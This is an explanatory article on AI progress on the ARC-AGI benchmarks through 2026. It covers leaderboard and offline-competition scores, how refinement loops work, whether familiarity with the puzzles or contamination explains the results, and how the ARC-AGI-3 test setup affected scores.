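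Many newer models still score far below the best ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), scored 36.5% in July 2026, when the best closed model was above 90%. In October, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%, less than o3. Some smaller models are catching up quickly, though. Inkling Small scored 40.1% at the end of July, and its successor scored 81.7% in early November.

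### The offline competition

ARC Prize holds its yearly competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Entrants submit a program that runs offline on the private set, so it can't call commercial models. ARC Prize limits computing costs to $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams took part. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA won with 24.03%, at about 20 cents per task. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%, and nobody came near the 85% target. According to NVIDIA, the winners had fine-tuned a model with only 4 billion parameters. They trained it on artificial puzzles and used test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before the model answers. The best commercial system at the time scored 54%.

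A year later, the offline entries had nearly caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set. ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus, and all the winning programs are open source.

EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the prize to the top score in the benchmark's final year, so ARC Prize would have awarded it whatever that score was. Chen's 91.25% would also have won under the old 85% rule.

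### How a refinement loop works

ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop, a procedure that repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. The best-known example is a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the system runs code, checks the result, fixes errors and combines several independent runs.

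The invented rounds below show how this can work on the puzzle in which a blue line joins the blue squares and recolours the rectangles it crosses.

1. The model studies the example pairs and writes a program that draws a blue line between the squares.
2. The system runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. The lines are right, but some rectangles have the wrong colour.
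3. The model receives its program and a list of the wrong cells. It adds a step that turns every rectangle blue.
4. The system runs the new program. The first example now matches, but the second has a rectangle that no line crosses, and the program has turned that one blue too.
5. The model changes the step so that it recolours only the rectangles a line crosses. Every example matches, so the system runs the program on the test grid.
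6. Several other runs start from scratch and produce their own answers. The system submits the two grids that the most runs agree on.

The examples make this possible because they supply correct answers to check against. But if no example has a line that just touches the edge of a rectangle, a program can match them all and still get that case wrong on the test grid.

Chollet had said that o3 was limited by its lack of such a check. Poetiq's loop avoids that limit by having the model write code. Berman's system instead refined instructions in ordinary English, so code isn't essential as long as something can apply the instructions to the examples.

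Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, a gain of about 28 tasks out of 120, but it also raised the cost per task almost 40-fold. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, which suggests that the method wasn't specific to one model.

The advantage didn't last, as GPT-5.2 scored almost as well that same month at a sixteenth of the cost. Reasoning models already do some refinement inside their chains of thought. In an example ARC Prize quotes, Opus 4.5 rejects a solution that fails one of the puzzle's requirements and tries another arrangement. ARC Prize expected companies to build more of this refinement into their products. The scores can't show how much of the later rise came from better refinement and how much from larger models or more training.

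Refinement can also help very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model. It starts with a guess at the output grid and revises it up to 16 times. It scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly more than the released o3.

### Does familiarity with the puzzles explain the scores?

ARC Prize had doubts about what the rising scores meant. In its review of 2025, it argued that AI reasoning works reliably only when the underlying model knows enough about the subject and something can check its answers. ARC-AGI-2 meets both conditions, because the internet holds a large amount of material about the puzzles and every puzzle comes with examples to check against. ARC Prize argued that people can reason well without that kind of prior knowledge.

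ARC Prize also believed that models were overfitting to the benchmark, meaning they had learned its particular features too closely. The hidden tasks resemble the public ones, so a model trained on enough public material could do well on both. ARC Prize didn't know whether companies had done this on purpose or how much it had raised the scores.

Its evidence came from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as rows of digits and doesn't mention ARC or say which colour each digit stands for. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours, so it had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training. But the colour code is public, so this doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden tasks, and knowing that 3 means green is little help in finding a rule.

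Leaks from the semi-private set would be a more serious problem. The 2026 competition used the private set, so it shows that a system can score above 90% without such leaks. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5, which didn't take part.

Results for Opus 5 allow a more direct check for memorisation. The answers to the public tasks are online, so a model that relied on memorising them should do much better on those tasks than on the semi-private ones. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model solved 114 of the 120 public tasks (95%) at its highest effort setting and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. One setting lower, it solved 110 public tasks (92%) and scored 88.3% on the semi-private set. Gaps of about four points on sets this small could be chance. Memorised public answers therefore can't explain much of the semi-private score, although this comparison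 would not detect a leak of the semi-private tasks.

Neither result addresses ARC Prize's broader argument, because all three sets contain the same kind of puzzle. A system that had practised on thousands of similar puzzles would do well on all three. One entry in the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't hold much general knowledge, so it presumably learned mainly from puzzles, which suggests that such practice helps a great deal. Solving new puzzles of a familiar kind is a real ability, but a narrower one than Chollet set out to measure.

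### What happened when the format changed

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, tested how well the models' skill carried over to something new. It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put humans at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%, while *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.51% as the best verified score at launch. Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 the month before. Chollet's wider point that people could create tasks that were easy for humans and hard for AI therefore still held.

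But the gap closed within months. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, scored 62.7% in September. Those scores come from ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize also tests models with a provider adapter, a developer setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

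| Model | Standard setup | Developer setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the first row. Faisal reports the other standard scores and the developer scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table, where the scores for the other three models match their developer results.

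The standard setup is better for comparing models because each one works under the same conditions, but it leaves out a memory that developers normally provide. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score. So part of the early gap between people and models came from how ARC Prize ran the test.

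Familiarity with the format may also have helped. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training aimed at such games could explain its jump. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3, allowing for chance. This would be consistent with some of its gain being specific to ARC-AGI-3, but one other benchmark isn't enough to tell.

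ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas, not just apply known ones. This may make it harder to apply Chollet's criterion for AGI, which concerns tasks that regular people find easy. Most people find it hard to invent something new, so a low AI score would be a poor measure of the gap between AI and people.

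### What other people forecast

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. Its author had not expected Gemini 3 Deep Think's score of 85% to be possible. The prediction failed within the year. GPT-6 reached 95.0% in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 passed 95% in November.

The post had suggested that people might have done so poorly on ARC-AGI-2 because the puzzles were ambiguous or because they were hard. The later scores favour the second explanation. If many puzzles had no single best answer, a model with two attempts at each would be very unlikely to score 95.8% unless it had seen the answers or learned the designers' habits.

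ARC Prize's expectations were partly right. In December 2025 it wrote that reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so cheaply still required new scientific ideas. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% two months later, which supported the first claim. Chen's offline program then passed 90% on a small budget within a year, so either the new ideas arrived quickly or ARC Prize had overestimated how many were needed.

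The Effective Altruism Forum post about o3's 3% score was a reasonable assessment of the models available at the time but a poor guide to later scores on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored ten times as high six months later.
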